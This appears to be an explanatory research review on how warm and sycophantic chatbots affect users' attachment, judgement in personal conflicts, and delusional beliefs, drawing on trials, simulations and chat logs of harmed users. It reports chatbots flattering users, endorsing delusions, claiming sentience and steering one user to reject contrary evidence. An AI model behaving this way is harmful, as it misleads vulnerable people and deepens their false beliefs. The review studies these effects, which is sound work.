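Attachment did not always increase with warmth. Kirk and colleagues fitted each outcome with a cubic curve in λ, the model's warmth setting. The curves for appeal and attachment rose with moderate warmth and fell when warmth became extreme. Engagement, attachment, the sense of friendship and the wish for future companionship all peaked at λ = 0.5. The warmest model scored lower on all four, perhaps because its displays of emotion seemed false. In drug addiction, by contrast, a larger dose typically strengthens dependence.

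The moderately warm model produced more attachment than the warmest one, but a tester looking for excessive warmth would probably object to the warmest. The researchers had GPT-4.1 score the warmth of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and the scores rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. They estimate that the median 2025 model was about as warm as their version at λ = 0.28. If the same relationship between warmth and attachment holds for commercial chatbots, a slightly warmer successor would produce more attachment.

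That condition may not hold. The experiment used only five doses, so the true peak could be well above or below 0.5. Llama-3.1-70B is also much smaller than the leading commercial models, and the comparison between its warmth and theirs relies on GPT-4.1's scores. The general shape of the curve is better supported than any specific value on it.

A short test would miss much of this, as the single-session group shows. A month after their one conversation, people in that group who had talked to a warm model were neither more interested in AI companionship nor more likely to believe that AI systems are conscious than the others. Warm models did increase both after a month of conversations. Some effects came sooner, and participants had decided within the first week how much they saw the chatbot as a friend. A review lasting a few weeks could catch those earlier effects if it gave the same people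 the model every day and asked them the right questions.

### Trials that found little harm, or some benefit

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) included a control group that did not use a chatbot, which Fang and colleagues' study lacked. Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika, a popular companion app, or to play word games, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Participants completed surveys on days 1, 7, 14 and 21. Chatting with Replika made no significant difference to their loneliness, social health or relationships.

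When the researchers looked at individuals, they found that those who most wanted company at the start tended to see more human qualities in Replika. People who saw more of these qualities reported that it had a greater impact on their relationships with family and friends. But the impact score measured distance from neutral in either direction, so a person who thought Replika had greatly improved their family life would score the same as one who thought it had done equal damage. The result helps identify who is most affected, but it is not evidence of harm.

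The trial was also small, with around 90 people in each group. A trial of that size would usually detect a difference only if it were about 0.4 standard deviations or more, several times larger than any effect on health that Kirk and colleagues measured. Guingrich and Graziano's result makes a large average harm from ten minutes a day unlikely, but the trial could have missed a small harm, or a serious one in a few people.

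*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) summarises a longer experiment, from the summer of 2024, before describing its own follow-up. For five weeks, 89 people used ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi for at least ten minutes a day on emotional tasks, such as managing stress or talking through personal struggles, while 60 others carried on as usual. The first group became more attached to the AI and saw it as more empathetic, but neither group reported a measurable rise in dependence. The experiment was too short to show whether attachment forms first and dependence needs more time, or whether most people can be attached to a chatbot without becoming dependent on it.

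There is also direct evidence of benefit over shorter periods. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) followed people for seven days and found that loneliness fell more among those who sent a companion chatbot more messages, the opposite of the pattern in Fang and colleagues' trial. The association only just reached statistical significance, and the number of words people wrote made no difference. People also chose how much to use the chatbot, so those who felt better may simply have kept talking. Suh and colleagues cite further evidence that structured mental-health programmes using AI can reduce anxiety and improve well-being, especially among lonelier people.

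These results may not conflict. A conversation can relieve loneliness for an evening without making someone less lonely a month later, and Kirk and colleagues found that the improvement in mood faded with repetition. A programme designed to treat anxiety also has a different purpose from a general chatbot used for company, so a benefit from one is little evidence of a benefit from the other.

### Following users for about a year

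*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, where people talk to fictional characters, mentors, romantic partners and other invented personalities. About 12 months later, 439 of them answered a second survey, and 108 of those had stopped using the service. People who used it most intensively at the start generally still did so a year later. They also confided in it more and used it more for companionship than lighter users did, even after the researchers adjusted for how much they had done so at the start. Using it for companionship at the start also predicted heavier use later, so the two habits may strengthen each other.

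The link with well-being was weaker. Heavy use at the start did not directly predict lower well-being a year later, but people whose use remained heavy did slightly worse. They also spent less time with other people in person, which accounted for most of the difference. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as displacement, in which time with a chatbot replaces time with friends and family. The estimated effects through continued use were only 0.02 or 0.03 standard deviations.

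The surveys can't show which change came first. Zhang and colleagues asked about time with other people only in the second survey, together with current chatbot use and well-being. Someone whose closest friends had moved away that year would report less company, more chatbot use and lower well-being, the same answers we would expect if chatbot use had replaced time with other people. Half of the participants had already been using Character.AI for more than a year when the study began, so it could not show how their habits started. The company may also have changed its models during the study, which the researchers could not check.

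A year after the five-week experiment ended, Suh and colleagues contacted the participants again, and 114 of the original 149 replied. The researchers measured problematic use, meaning use that a person finds hard to control and that interferes with the rest of life. It was generally low, averaging 1.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and only seven people scored above the midpoint.

People's reasons for using AI predicted how problematic their use had become a year later. Those who had initially reported any wish to escape from problems or find company scored about half a point higher than those who had reported none. What people used AI for at the follow-up explained more of this than how often they used it, and the strongest link was with using it to manage feelings or overcome difficulties. If that is right, hours of use alone would be a poor warning sign for a company to monitor. Fang and colleagues,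 by contrast, found worse outcomes with heavier use, whatever type of conversation people were assigned.

Part of the link may come from overlap between the questions, since the scale for problematic use includes turning to AI to relieve helplessness or anxiety, which is close to using it to manage feelings. People answered both sets of questions in the same survey, so it is again unknown which came first. Suh and colleagues also left out an item about anxiety and irritability when AI is unavailable, because it overlapped with a separate scale for dependence. Their main result therefore concerns loss of control more than the distress at separation that defines emotional dependence. They also measured problematic use only once, so they cannot show that it had increased.

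The same study includes a rare year-long comparison of randomly assigned groups. People assigned in the original experiment to five weeks of emotional conversations did not differ significantly from the others on dependence, problematic use or loneliness. They were somewhat lonelier, but the difference was not significant after the team corrected for multiple comparisons. With only 69 people in one group and 45 in the other, this is weak evidence of safety, but it does suggest that a few weeks of short, assigned conversations do not commonly cause lasting dependence.

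In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025), Yuan, Zhang and colleagues looked for the same changes in Reddit posts. They identified 3,451 users who wrote about "my Replika" or "my Rep", and compared each person's posts from the year before they first wrote in a Replika forum with their posts from the year after. They did the same for three other groups: users of general chatbots such as ChatGPT, users of voice assistants, and people who did not post about AI assistants.

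This design is a quasi-experiment, in which researchers imitate a trial using data on choices people made for themselves. Yuan and colleagues matched Replika users with similar people in the other groups, then subtracted the change in the matched group's language from the change in the Replika users' language, so that any trend common to all of them would cancel out. Replika users wrote more about grief and about other people, and their posts contained more language associated with loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts.

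Subtraction removes influences the groups share, but not those that affected only the Replika users. A bereaved person might download a companion app and write about grief because of the same death. Joining a forum where people discuss loneliness openly may also change what someone writes without changing how they feel. It is unclear when someone started using the app, because people may use it for months before first posting about it. Interviews with 18 users revealed emotional support and practice at socialising, but also over-reliance and withdrawal.

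Hedrih (2026), writing for the news site PsyPost, describes another 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries. The researchers concluded that loneliness may lead people to seek company from chatbots, which may in turn deepen their loneliness. If so, there is a stronger case for following people for longer, because each turn of the cycle could be too small to notice within a month.

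### What four weeks can establish

A four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues shows that a chatbot's personality can cause attachment. Participants did not choose their model, so the model's warmth explains why some became more attached and keener on AI companionship than others. The trial also gives good evidence that the appeal of warmth fades and that a month of short conversations with a warm model does not improve the average adult's mental health. Nobody has yet repeated the trial with a leading commercial model.

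The trials have not established that ordinary chatbot use makes people lonelier. The evidence for this at one month is that voluntary use was linked to worse outcomes, and the only trial covered here that compared a companion chatbot with a task involving no AI found no significant effect on loneliness. Over a year, the surveys and Reddit data fit a slow cycle of heavier use and less human company, but they fit other explanations nearly as well. A year-long trial could distinguish between these explanations, but it would have to keep some people who want to use chatbots away from them the whole time.

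### Who is missing

In the studies that give participants' ages, all the participants were adults. Zhang and colleagues cite a national survey in which about three-quarters of American teenagers had used an AI companion, and more than half used one at least a few times a month. Teenagers may become attached faster or slower than adults, or move on more easily, but results from adults cannot show which.

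People with mental-health conditions are hard to keep in a study. In Suh and colleagues' study, 74 per cent of those who dropped out had reported a mental-health condition at the start, compared with 47 per cent of those who stayed. Kirk and colleagues monitored participants throughout to protect them, but a monitored volunteer is less likely to reach a crisis than someone alone at home. The researchers note that a study of the general population may not show what happens to vulnerable users.

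The trials also involved far less use than the worst reported cases. Participants were required to talk to a chatbot for five or ten minutes a day, and only 4 per cent of those in Kirk and colleagues' trial had used AI daily for companionship or emotional support beforehand. The longer surveys recruited more experienced users, but Zhang and colleagues found that the heaviest users were less likely to return for follow-up.

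Dropout could make the studies either understate or overstate the true harm, because in Zhang and colleagues' survey people with higher well-being were also less likely to return. About 60 per cent of the original participants were no longer active on the paid survey site where the team had recruited them, and most of them may have left for reasons unconnected with chatbots. The team corrected statistically for the differences it had measured, but could not correct for what happened to people after they left. A user who has cut off contact with other people, as Eugene Torres did, is probably among the least likely to answer a second survey.

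## What do weeks of advice from a sycophantic chatbot change?

The warmth that increased attachment in the trial by Kirk and colleagues mostly concerns how a chatbot talks to people. Sycophancy also affects what a chatbot tells people about their own conduct, so it can change how they treat others. Researchers have measured some of sycophancy's effects after one conversation and others over three weeks.

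### What one conversation does

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often chatbots side with people who ask for advice. They gave 11 leading models thousands of descriptions of things people had done or meant to do, and used another language model to judge whether each reply endorsed the action. On general requests for advice, humans endorsed the action 39 per cent of the time, and the models' rate was about 48 percentage points higher on average. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was to blame. Readers had blamed the poster in every case, but the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of them.

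Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, object that Reddit users tend to be argumentative, so their judgements would make people in general look less agreeable than they are. Cheng and colleagues report that their result held when they used judgements from paid online participants instead. Maier and colleagues also compared chatbot and human advice more directly by having people discuss a decision in a live text chat with either ChatGPT or another participant. ChatGPT affirmed what the person wanted to do in 87 per cent of conversations, and human advisers did so in 47 per cent.

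Cheng and colleagues then tested how this agreement affects people. In two experiments with 1,605 participants, each person imagined being in one of four disputes where forum readers had blamed the person posting, then read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or said they had been in the wrong. In a third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives for eight turns with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed either to endorse or to disapprove of the participant's actions.

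People who received the sycophantic replies rated themselves as more in the right, by 62 and 43 per cent in the imagined disputes and 25 per cent in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour, by 28 and 21 per cent in the imagined disputes and 10 per cent in the real ones. On seven-point scales, the differences in the real disputes were about one point for being in the right and half a point for willingness to make amends. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50 per cent of those who had received sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 per cent of those who had received disapproving ones.

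A friendlier tone did not explain the effect. In one of the experiments, whether replies sounded warm and human or neutral and mechanical made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. A company could therefore make its chatbot sound less gushing without changing its effect on users' judgement.

The experiments had no neutral condition because, the researchers explain, participants often took supposedly neutral replies as approval. Without one, the experiments can't show how much of the gap came from endorsement and how much from criticism. In the real conflicts, nobody independently judged who was at fault, so some people who came away feeling more justified may have been right. Cheng and colleagues also measured these attitudes just after the conversation, so we don't know whether someone who decided not to apologise would feel the same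 a week later.

### Three weeks of advice

Between January and April 2026, a team that included some of the same researchers ran five studies with 3,075 participants in total. The longest was a three-week trial with 1,364 American adults, recruited to match the census on age, gender and ethnicity. The team randomly assigned each person to a sycophantic AI, a neutral one, a challenging one or no AI.

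All three AIs used the same version of GPT-4o. The team instructed the sycophantic one to affirm the user. The neutral one wrote a reply and then removed any validating language from it, because language models tend to be agreeable even without instructions. The challenging one started with a hidden exchange in which a user asked it to point out contradictions and flaws in the user's reasoning.

Participants with an AI had 12 conversations of 7 to 20 turns, roughly one every other day. They chose from 16 topics, each involving a possibly unwise decision, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The AI had no memory of earlier conversations. Participants without an AI only answered surveys at the start and end.

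By the end, people with the sycophantic AI were nearly as likely to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. The gap was smaller than in the comparison group by about a fifth of a standard deviation (d = 0.19). If the answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the sycophantic group would lean further towards the AI than one from the comparison group about 55 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no effect.

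Participants also became slightly less satisfied with real social contact, which they rated 5.51 out of 7 with the sycophantic AI and 5.70 without it. They spent as much time with other people as before, so the trial did not show the displacement of human contact that Zhang and colleagues suspected among heavy Character.AI users.

The team also measured intellectual humility, or how ready people are to accept that they might be wrong. The chatbot that made people feel understood did not make them humbler, although earlier psychological research had suggested that feeling understood by a partner does. The sycophantic AI's effect on emotional well-being did not differ from that of the other two, in line with Kirk and colleagues' results for warm models.

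### Which effects needed weeks

The shift in advice-seeking appeared early in the three-week trial and persisted. Of the measures the team took after every session, only participants' sense of being understood by the AI rose over time. For most of what the team measured, then, the trial showed an early effect that lasted rather than one that grew with each conversation.

The shorter studies in the series explain why so much appeared early. In one, 391 people discussed a personal situation with either the sycophantic or the neutral AI. After a single conversation, those who used the sycophantic AI had already received the emotional support and boost to self-esteem that people usually expect from friends and family. In another, with 592 people, one conversation with the sycophantic AI led participants to expect that making someone close to them understand the same situation would take more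 effort.

Preferences can also begin to shift within minutes. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, randomly assigned people to talk about a recent emotional experience with an AI or another person for five minutes. Those who talked to the AI became more willing to choose one again. The researchers had told the AI to be supportive and empathetic, which differs from being sycophantic, so this is only indirect evidence.

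| Effect on the user | When it appeared | What a one-day test could show |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling more in the right and less willing to make amends | After one conversation | The effect, but not how long it lasts |
| Trusting the chatbot more and wanting to return | After one conversation | The effect, though a company may read it as success |
| Expecting more effort to be understood by someone close | After one conversation | The effect |
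| Asking the chatbot almost as readily as friends and family | Early in the three-week trial, then persisted | Possibly the beginning |
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | At first, then rose across sessions | The starting level, but not the rise |
| Lower satisfaction with real social contact | Over the three weeks | Very little, because people need time to see friends |

A one-day test could therefore have caught the effects at the top of the table, if testers had asked participants about their own conflicts and relationships. Cheng and colleagues want regulators to require an even simpler check before release, a behavioural audit that measures how often a model endorses what users have done. The audit needs no participants and would fit in any review window. But it took a trial lasting weeks to show that people who talk to a sycophantic AI also become less satisfied with their friends.

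Shi and colleagues also analysed a study that matches Fang and colleagues' ChatGPT trial in size, length and assigned topics. Daily conversations shifted people's preferences towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations became personal. A month-long test in which people mostly use the chatbot for office work could miss this shift.

### Why users' approval is a poor safety signal

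In the last of the five studies, 500 people tried all three AIs without knowing which was which. Of these, 54.6 per cent chose the sycophantic one as the AI they wanted to keep talking to, compared with about a third expected by chance. People who chose it mostly said it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

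Cheng and colleagues found that people also preferred sycophantic replies when those replies had just affected their judgement. Participants rated them 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality and were 13 per cent more likely to say they would use the model again. An A/B test that measured satisfaction or repeat use would therefore favour the model that made people less willing to apologise. The thumbs-up signal used in training GPT-4o had the same weakness.

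Approval can also fail to distinguish a mildly sycophantic model from an extreme one. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini several sets of instructions and repeatedly pushed each version towards wrong answers to factual questions. The version told to put accuracy first ended with 81.9 per cent of its answers correct, compared with 59.6 per cent for the version with no special instructions and 8.7 per cent for the most sycophantic version.

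When 200 people then discussed policy questions with these versions, they rated the accurate one lowest for respect and satisfaction. The most sycophantic version did no better than the ordinary one on either measure. Ratings would have counted against the most reliable model and would not have identified the worst. Naveed and Fain caution that their instructions changed tone as well as agreement, so people may have disliked the accurate version's tone more than its disagreement. They also measured accuracy and approval in separate tasks.

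A warning can lower people's opinion of a chatbot without reducing its influence on them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a sycophantic chatbot. Some saw a banner warning that it might validate them even when they were wrong. These people trusted the chatbot less and were less inclined to return to it, but they felt about as justified in their conflict as people who saw no warning, and were no more willing to make amends. The estimates for how justified people felt are consistent with a small benefit of up to about 0.2 standard deviations, so the labels may help a little, but a fall in trust doesn't show that users are safer.

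A company would learn more about a chatbot's sycophancy by asking users whether it ever disagreed with them than by asking whether they liked it. Participants in Maier and colleagues' study recognised that the chatbot was more likely than a human adviser to agree with and reassure them. They also trusted it more, and people who saw their adviser as more sycophantic tended to see it as less manipulative.

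### How serious are these effects?

The effects over three weeks were small. The shift in advice-seeking only just exceeds 0.15 standard deviations, which Ibrahim and colleagues set in advance as the smallest effect worth attention in their study of warning labels. The three-week trial also used topics where bad advice could do the most damage, so conversations about recipes or spreadsheets would presumably have less effect.

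A small average shift can still matter across hundreds of millions of users. Suppose a problem begins two standard deviations above the average, a point that about 2.3 per cent of people normally exceed. If everyone moved 0.19 standard deviations towards it, about 3.5 per cent would exceed it, an increase of about half. This is only an illustration, because nobody has shown that everyone shifts equally or where such a problem would begin. The team looked for signs that the effects were concentrated among people with weaker social ties, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI, and found none.

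No one knows whether the effects would grow after the third week. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) collects evidence from technology companies' experiments. In one, at the music service Pandora, the effects of changing the number of adverts could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months. But people may react differently to advice than to adverts, and in Kirk and colleagues' trial the appeal of a warm chatbot faded with use.

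The lack of memory in the trial is a better reason to think it understated the effects. *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, an article from MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department, describes research on conversations with more context and memory than standard tests include. If memory makes a chatbot more agreeable, people who use one that remembers them may get more sycophancy than the trial's participants did.

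Nearly all the outcomes are also self-reported, and the best test of actual behaviour found no effect. Maier and colleagues entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much they would give to a malaria charity if they won, telling them the researchers would carry out their choice with real money. People who had discussed the choice with ChatGPT pledged £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 after talking to another person and £30.40 with no advice. These differences were not statistically significant, even though participants found ChatGPT much more convincing than the human advisers.

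This is a good reason to doubt that people who praise an adviser will always follow it. It is weaker evidence about sycophancy in personal conflicts, because participants had no quarrel to justify, and the human and AI advisers who suggested an amount suggested almost the same one, about £36. The study also compared a chatbot with people, so it could not show what effect a less sycophantic chatbot would have had. A more relevant test would record whether people who discussed a real conflict with a chatbot later apologised.

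The trial's participants did not choose their AI, whereas people ordinarily decide for themselves whether to ask a chatbot about their marriage. Shi and colleagues asked people whether they would rather talk to a human or an AI, then assigned them to one at random. Only people who had wanted an AI rated its support better than a human's. Talking to an AI made people more willing to choose one again, whatever their initial preference. Trials that assign people to an AI may therefore misjudge how much regular users like its support, but the shift towards asking it again does not seem to depend on having chosen it.

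## How do long exchanges with a chatbot reinforce delusions?

In the trials of sycophantic advice, agreement made people surer that they had behaved well in a quarrel. Many researchers suspect that agreement can also turn a passing suspicion into a delusion, through a loop in which the user mentions the suspicion, the chatbot affirms it, and the user returns more confident, with a stronger claim for the chatbot to affirm. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with social media, where influence runs mostly from the feed to the reader. In a conversation, the user's messages shape the chatbot's replies, which in turn shape the user's beliefs.

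The reported cases tend to begin with ordinary use. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, a 2026 review, describes a common course in which someone uses a chatbot for practical tasks, moves on to personal questions, and gradually loses touch with reality as the chatbot keeps agreeing. Au Yeung and colleagues find that the delusions usually concern a spiritual awakening or hidden truth about reality, a conscious or godlike AI, or a chatbot that returns the user's love. These descriptions come mostly from press stories and a few clinical reports, so they may partly reflect which cases journalists choose to cover.

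### What is a delusion, and why do researchers dispute the name "AI psychosis"?

The DSM-5-TR, the diagnostic manual of American psychiatry, defines delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". The World Health Organization's manual, ICD-11, adds that the beliefs are not normal in the person's culture. A false belief is therefore not necessarily a delusion. For example, someone who thinks they have disproved a famous theorem, but drops the idea when a mathematician points out the error, does not have one.

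Psychosis can include delusions, hallucinations, disorganised speech and an inability to function normally. The cases associated with chatbots consist mainly of delusions, and reports of hallucinations are rare. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the term "AI delusions", which names a symptom rather than a diagnosis.

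Critics also object that the label "AI psychosis" implies that AI caused the illness. Au Yeung and colleagues prefer "AI-associated psychosis" for this reason. *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”* (Hudon and Stip, 2025) keeps the popular term but uses it only as a description, without claiming causation. People also already apply the term to mania without psychosis and to intense emotional dependence, which may need different treatment. Existing diagnoses may be sufficient, since a psychiatrist can diagnose a brief psychotic disorder and record chatbot use as a contributing factor.

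Au Yeung and colleagues think, however, that a recognised name would prompt doctors to ask new patients about chatbots and help researchers count cases consistently. They compare this with gaming disorder, whose inclusion in the diagnostic manuals raised awareness of problem gaming. A name can have these benefits before the cause is known, provided that everyone who counts cases uses the same definition, but psychiatrists have not yet agreed on one.

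### A mathematical model of the loop

Chandra and colleagues built a model to test whether a chatbot's agreement could lead even a perfectly rational person to a false belief. Their simulated user is an ideal Bayesian, who assigns a probability to a belief and revises it correctly with each new piece of evidence. If this user can spiral into a false belief, then such spirals don't require careless thinking.

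In their example, vaccines are either safe or dangerous, and in the simulated world they are safe. The user starts out undecided, at 50 per cent. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, chosen at random according to their current belief. A user who is 70 per cent sure that vaccines are dangerous says so 70 per cent of the time.
2. The chatbot privately draws two facts, such as the day's headlines. Because vaccines are safe, each fact has a 3/5 chance of pointing to safety and a 2/5 chance of pointing to danger. If vaccines were dangerous, these chances would be reversed.
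3. The chatbot chooses what to report. An impartial reply states one of the two facts, picked at random. A sycophantic reply makes whichever claim best supports the opinion the user has just voiced, even if the claim is false.
4. The user takes the reply for an impartial one and updates their belief.

The sycophancy rate, written π, is the probability that a reply is sycophantic. It ranges from 0, for a chatbot that is always impartial, to 1, for one that is always sycophantic. The chatbot never tries to persuade the user of anything in particular, and would support the opposite opinion just as readily if the user voiced it.

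Suppose a user voices the false belief that vaccines are dangerous, and the chatbot affirms it with a claim that points to danger. Such a claim would have a probability of 3/5 if vaccines were dangerous and 2/5 if they were safe. A user who applies Bayes' rule therefore multiplies the odds of danger by 1.5, the ratio of these probabilities. The odds start at 1 to 1, so *n* affirming replies in a row raise them to 1.5ⁿ to 1.

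| Affirming replies in a row | Odds of the false belief | User's confidence in it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 7.6 to 1 | 88% |
| 11 | 86 to 1 | 98.9% |
| 12 | 130 to 1 | 99.2% |

Chandra and colleagues call a spiral catastrophic if the user becomes at least 99 per cent confident in the false belief within 100 rounds. This takes at least twelve affirming replies. Most simulated users take longer because they sometimes voice the true opinion, and a sycophantic chatbot affirms that too, which cancels one earlier step towards the false belief.

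The steps don't cancel out in the long run, because a more confident user voices the false belief more often and so gets it affirmed more often. If a user is already almost certain and the chatbot has π = 0.5, half the replies are sycophantic, and nearly all of these affirm the false belief. Two in five of the impartial replies also happen to support it. About 70 per cent of all replies therefore make the user more certain.

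The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations at each sycophancy rate π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. With an impartial chatbot (π = 0), catastrophic spirals were very rare and came from unlucky runs of misleading facts. They became more common as π rose, and the increase was already statistically significant at π = 0.1. At π = 1, half of all users spiralled, because the replies contained no information about the truth and a user's first stated opinion tended to decide the outcome.

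The team also simulated a chatbot that sometimes made claims at random, regardless of what the user had said. It caused some spirals too, but fewer than the sycophantic chatbot did at every rate above zero. Much of the effect therefore comes from matching the claims to the user's opinion, rather than from false information alone.

### Would truthful chatbots or better-informed users prevent it?

Stopping chatbots from inventing things may not stop them from reinforcing false beliefs. Chandra and colleagues simulated a sycophantic chatbot that could state only truths but could choose which of two facts to mention in each round. If vaccines are safe, each fact has a 40 per cent chance of pointing to danger, so an impartial chatbot would support the false belief that they are dangerous in 40 per cent of rounds. The sycophantic one can do so whenever at least one of its facts points to danger,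 which happens in 1 − (3/5)², or 64 per cent, of rounds. The user is misled by assuming that the chatbot picked the fact at random.

Truthfulness reduced the number of catastrophic spirals, but they still became more common as sycophancy increased, with a significant rise at π = 0.1. Giving a chatbot reliable sources and reducing its factual errors would therefore not necessarily solve the problem.

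The team also simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and uses its replies to estimate how sycophantic it is. These informed users spiralled much less often, but when π was between 0.1 and 0.5 they were still at greater risk than with an impartial chatbot. At higher rates the risk declined, because constant agreement is easy to detect and the user learns to ignore it. A moderately sycophantic chatbot is harder to ignore, since some of its replies are informative.

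Combining the remedies did not remove the danger either. When an informed user talked to a truth-only chatbot, spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial one when π was 0.2 or higher. The truth-only chatbot was more dangerous to informed users than one that could invent claims. Chandra and colleagues suggest this is because a biased selection of facts is harder to notice than a series of fabrications.

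This fits the case of Allan Brooks, who became convinced that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Like Eugene Torres, he came to suspect that his chatbot was sycophantic, but his delusion kept deepening. It also fits the experiment in which warning labels lowered people's trust in a chatbot but not its influence on them, although that experiment concerned quarrels rather than delusions.

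### Rounds are not weeks

The model measures time only in rounds of conversation, so its results are the same whether a hundred rounds take one evening or three months. The simulated user doesn't sleep, forget or talk to anyone else between rounds. The model therefore can't be used to estimate time to onset, and it doesn't imply that a spiral must be slow. If real spirals take weeks, the cause must be something the model omits, such as how often people return to the subject or how long they take to start treating a chatbot as an authority.

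The outcome also depends on how likely a person thinks the idea is at the start, and few people give even odds to the idea that they live in a false universe. By the same arithmetic, someone who gave it one chance in a thousand would need 29 affirming replies in a row to pass 99 per cent, and at first would hardly ever voice the idea. Chandra and colleagues report that a stronger initial belief in the truth makes spirals rarer overall, although sycophancy still increases them. The model explains how a suspicion grows once a person takes it seriously better than it explains where the suspicion came from.

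Chandra and colleagues describe their ideal user as an upper limit on how well real people could resist. That is reasonable for someone who relies entirely on the chatbot, but real people can also close the app or ask a friend. The sycophancy rate is uncertain too. Chandra and colleagues take their estimate of 50 to 70 per cent from a benchmark called SycEval. Au Yeung and colleagues cite the same benchmark for a rate of about 15 per cent for a narrower behaviour, in which a chatbot abandons a correct answer to agree with a user's mistake. The lower figure may be closer to what happens with false beliefs. The simulated harm appeared even at 10 per cent, so the general conclusion holds, but the model can't predict how many real users would spiral.

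*Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that accounts based on sycophancy focus too narrowly on beliefs. Chandra and colleagues partly agree. They note that people in these cases often spend excessive time with the chatbot and withdraw from others, and their model covers neither behavior.

### What the chat logs of harmed users contain

Moore and colleagues have made the most detailed study so far of real delusional spirals. They collected the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The users or their families provided the logs, some through a survey and others through the Human Line Project. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was mostly GPT-4o. One of the 19 died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

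The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for what a message might contain, such as a user expressing a delusion or a chatbot claiming to be sentient. Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then applied the codes to every message. On 560 examples that the researchers also coded, the model agreed with them 78 per cent of the time. Agreement varied widely between codes, so the table also shows how many of the messages the model flagged in this check were confirmed by most human judges.

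| What the message contained | Average share of messages | Flags that people confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot praised or encouraged the user | 65% | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot gave the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot endorsed a delusion | 29% | 9 of 12 |
| Chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient | 21% | 13 of 14 |
| User expressed a delusion | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |
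| User expressed romantic interest in the chatbot | 6% | 9 of 12 |

The figure in the second row is probably much too high, since people rejected most of the flags they checked. The findings about claims of sentience are more reliable. Delusional statements were nearly twice as common in the chatbots' messages as in the users', but this does not show who introduced the ideas.

Parts of the individual histories resemble the loop. One user asked for career advice and later planned a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. Another discussed physics, came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future, and decided to notify space agencies. A third gave the chatbot articles and accounts from people they knew that contradicted their beliefs about AI sentience. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger for having discovered something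 others wanted to suppress. Delusions by definition persist despite contrary evidence, and here the chatbot helped the user reject it.

### Long conversations and long histories

Moore and colleagues tested whether certain kinds of message were associated with longer conversations. For each kind, they used a regression to predict how many messages remained, controlling for how far through the conversation the message came. After a message from either side expressing romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After a chatbot claimed or implied sentience, it was more than 50 per cent longer.

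These correlations could run either way. A declaration of love may keep someone talking, or people who are already absorbed may talk for longer and eventually declare their love. Long conversations also contribute far more messages than short ones, so a few people's habits may strongly affect the results in a sample of 19. The short-term pattern is clearer. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Fifteen of the 19 users expressed romantic interest at least five times.

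Eleven of the logs have dates, and they span 346 to 1,006 days from first message to last, with a median of 583. These spans include any ordinary use before and after the spiral. In ten of the 11, the user's longest conversation came in the first half of their history. Moore and colleagues say only that some participants spent weeks deluded. The dated logs could probably show how long each person had used the chatbot before the delusions began, but the published analysis uses each message's position in its conversation instead.

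A spiral can also develop across many separate conversations. The longest conversation in the logs had 5,067 messages, but the median had 14. Users found ways to carry a shared story from one conversation to the next, including rituals and coded messages meant to preserve "their" chatbot. One user asked the chatbot for a text that would keep its personality, then pasted it into one conversation after another, revising it along the way. A tester who has one very long exchange with a model would miss this, because it is the user who carries the story between conversations.

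### Does the chatbot influence the user or only echo them?

A user with a growing delusion would probably fill a log with delusional messages whatever the chatbot wrote. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used logs from the same project to try to distinguish the chatbot's influence on the user from its echoing of the user. They had a language model label whether each message endorsed a delusion, then built a statistical model to predict the next label from the earlier ones.

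In their model, each delusional message makes later ones more likely, and this influence fades with every turn. Influence can pass from user to chatbot, from chatbot to user, and from each one's earlier messages to their own later ones. When the team refitted the model without any influence from chatbot to user, it matched the logs significantly worse. Knowing what the chatbot had written helped to predict the user's next message, even after allowing for what the user had written before.

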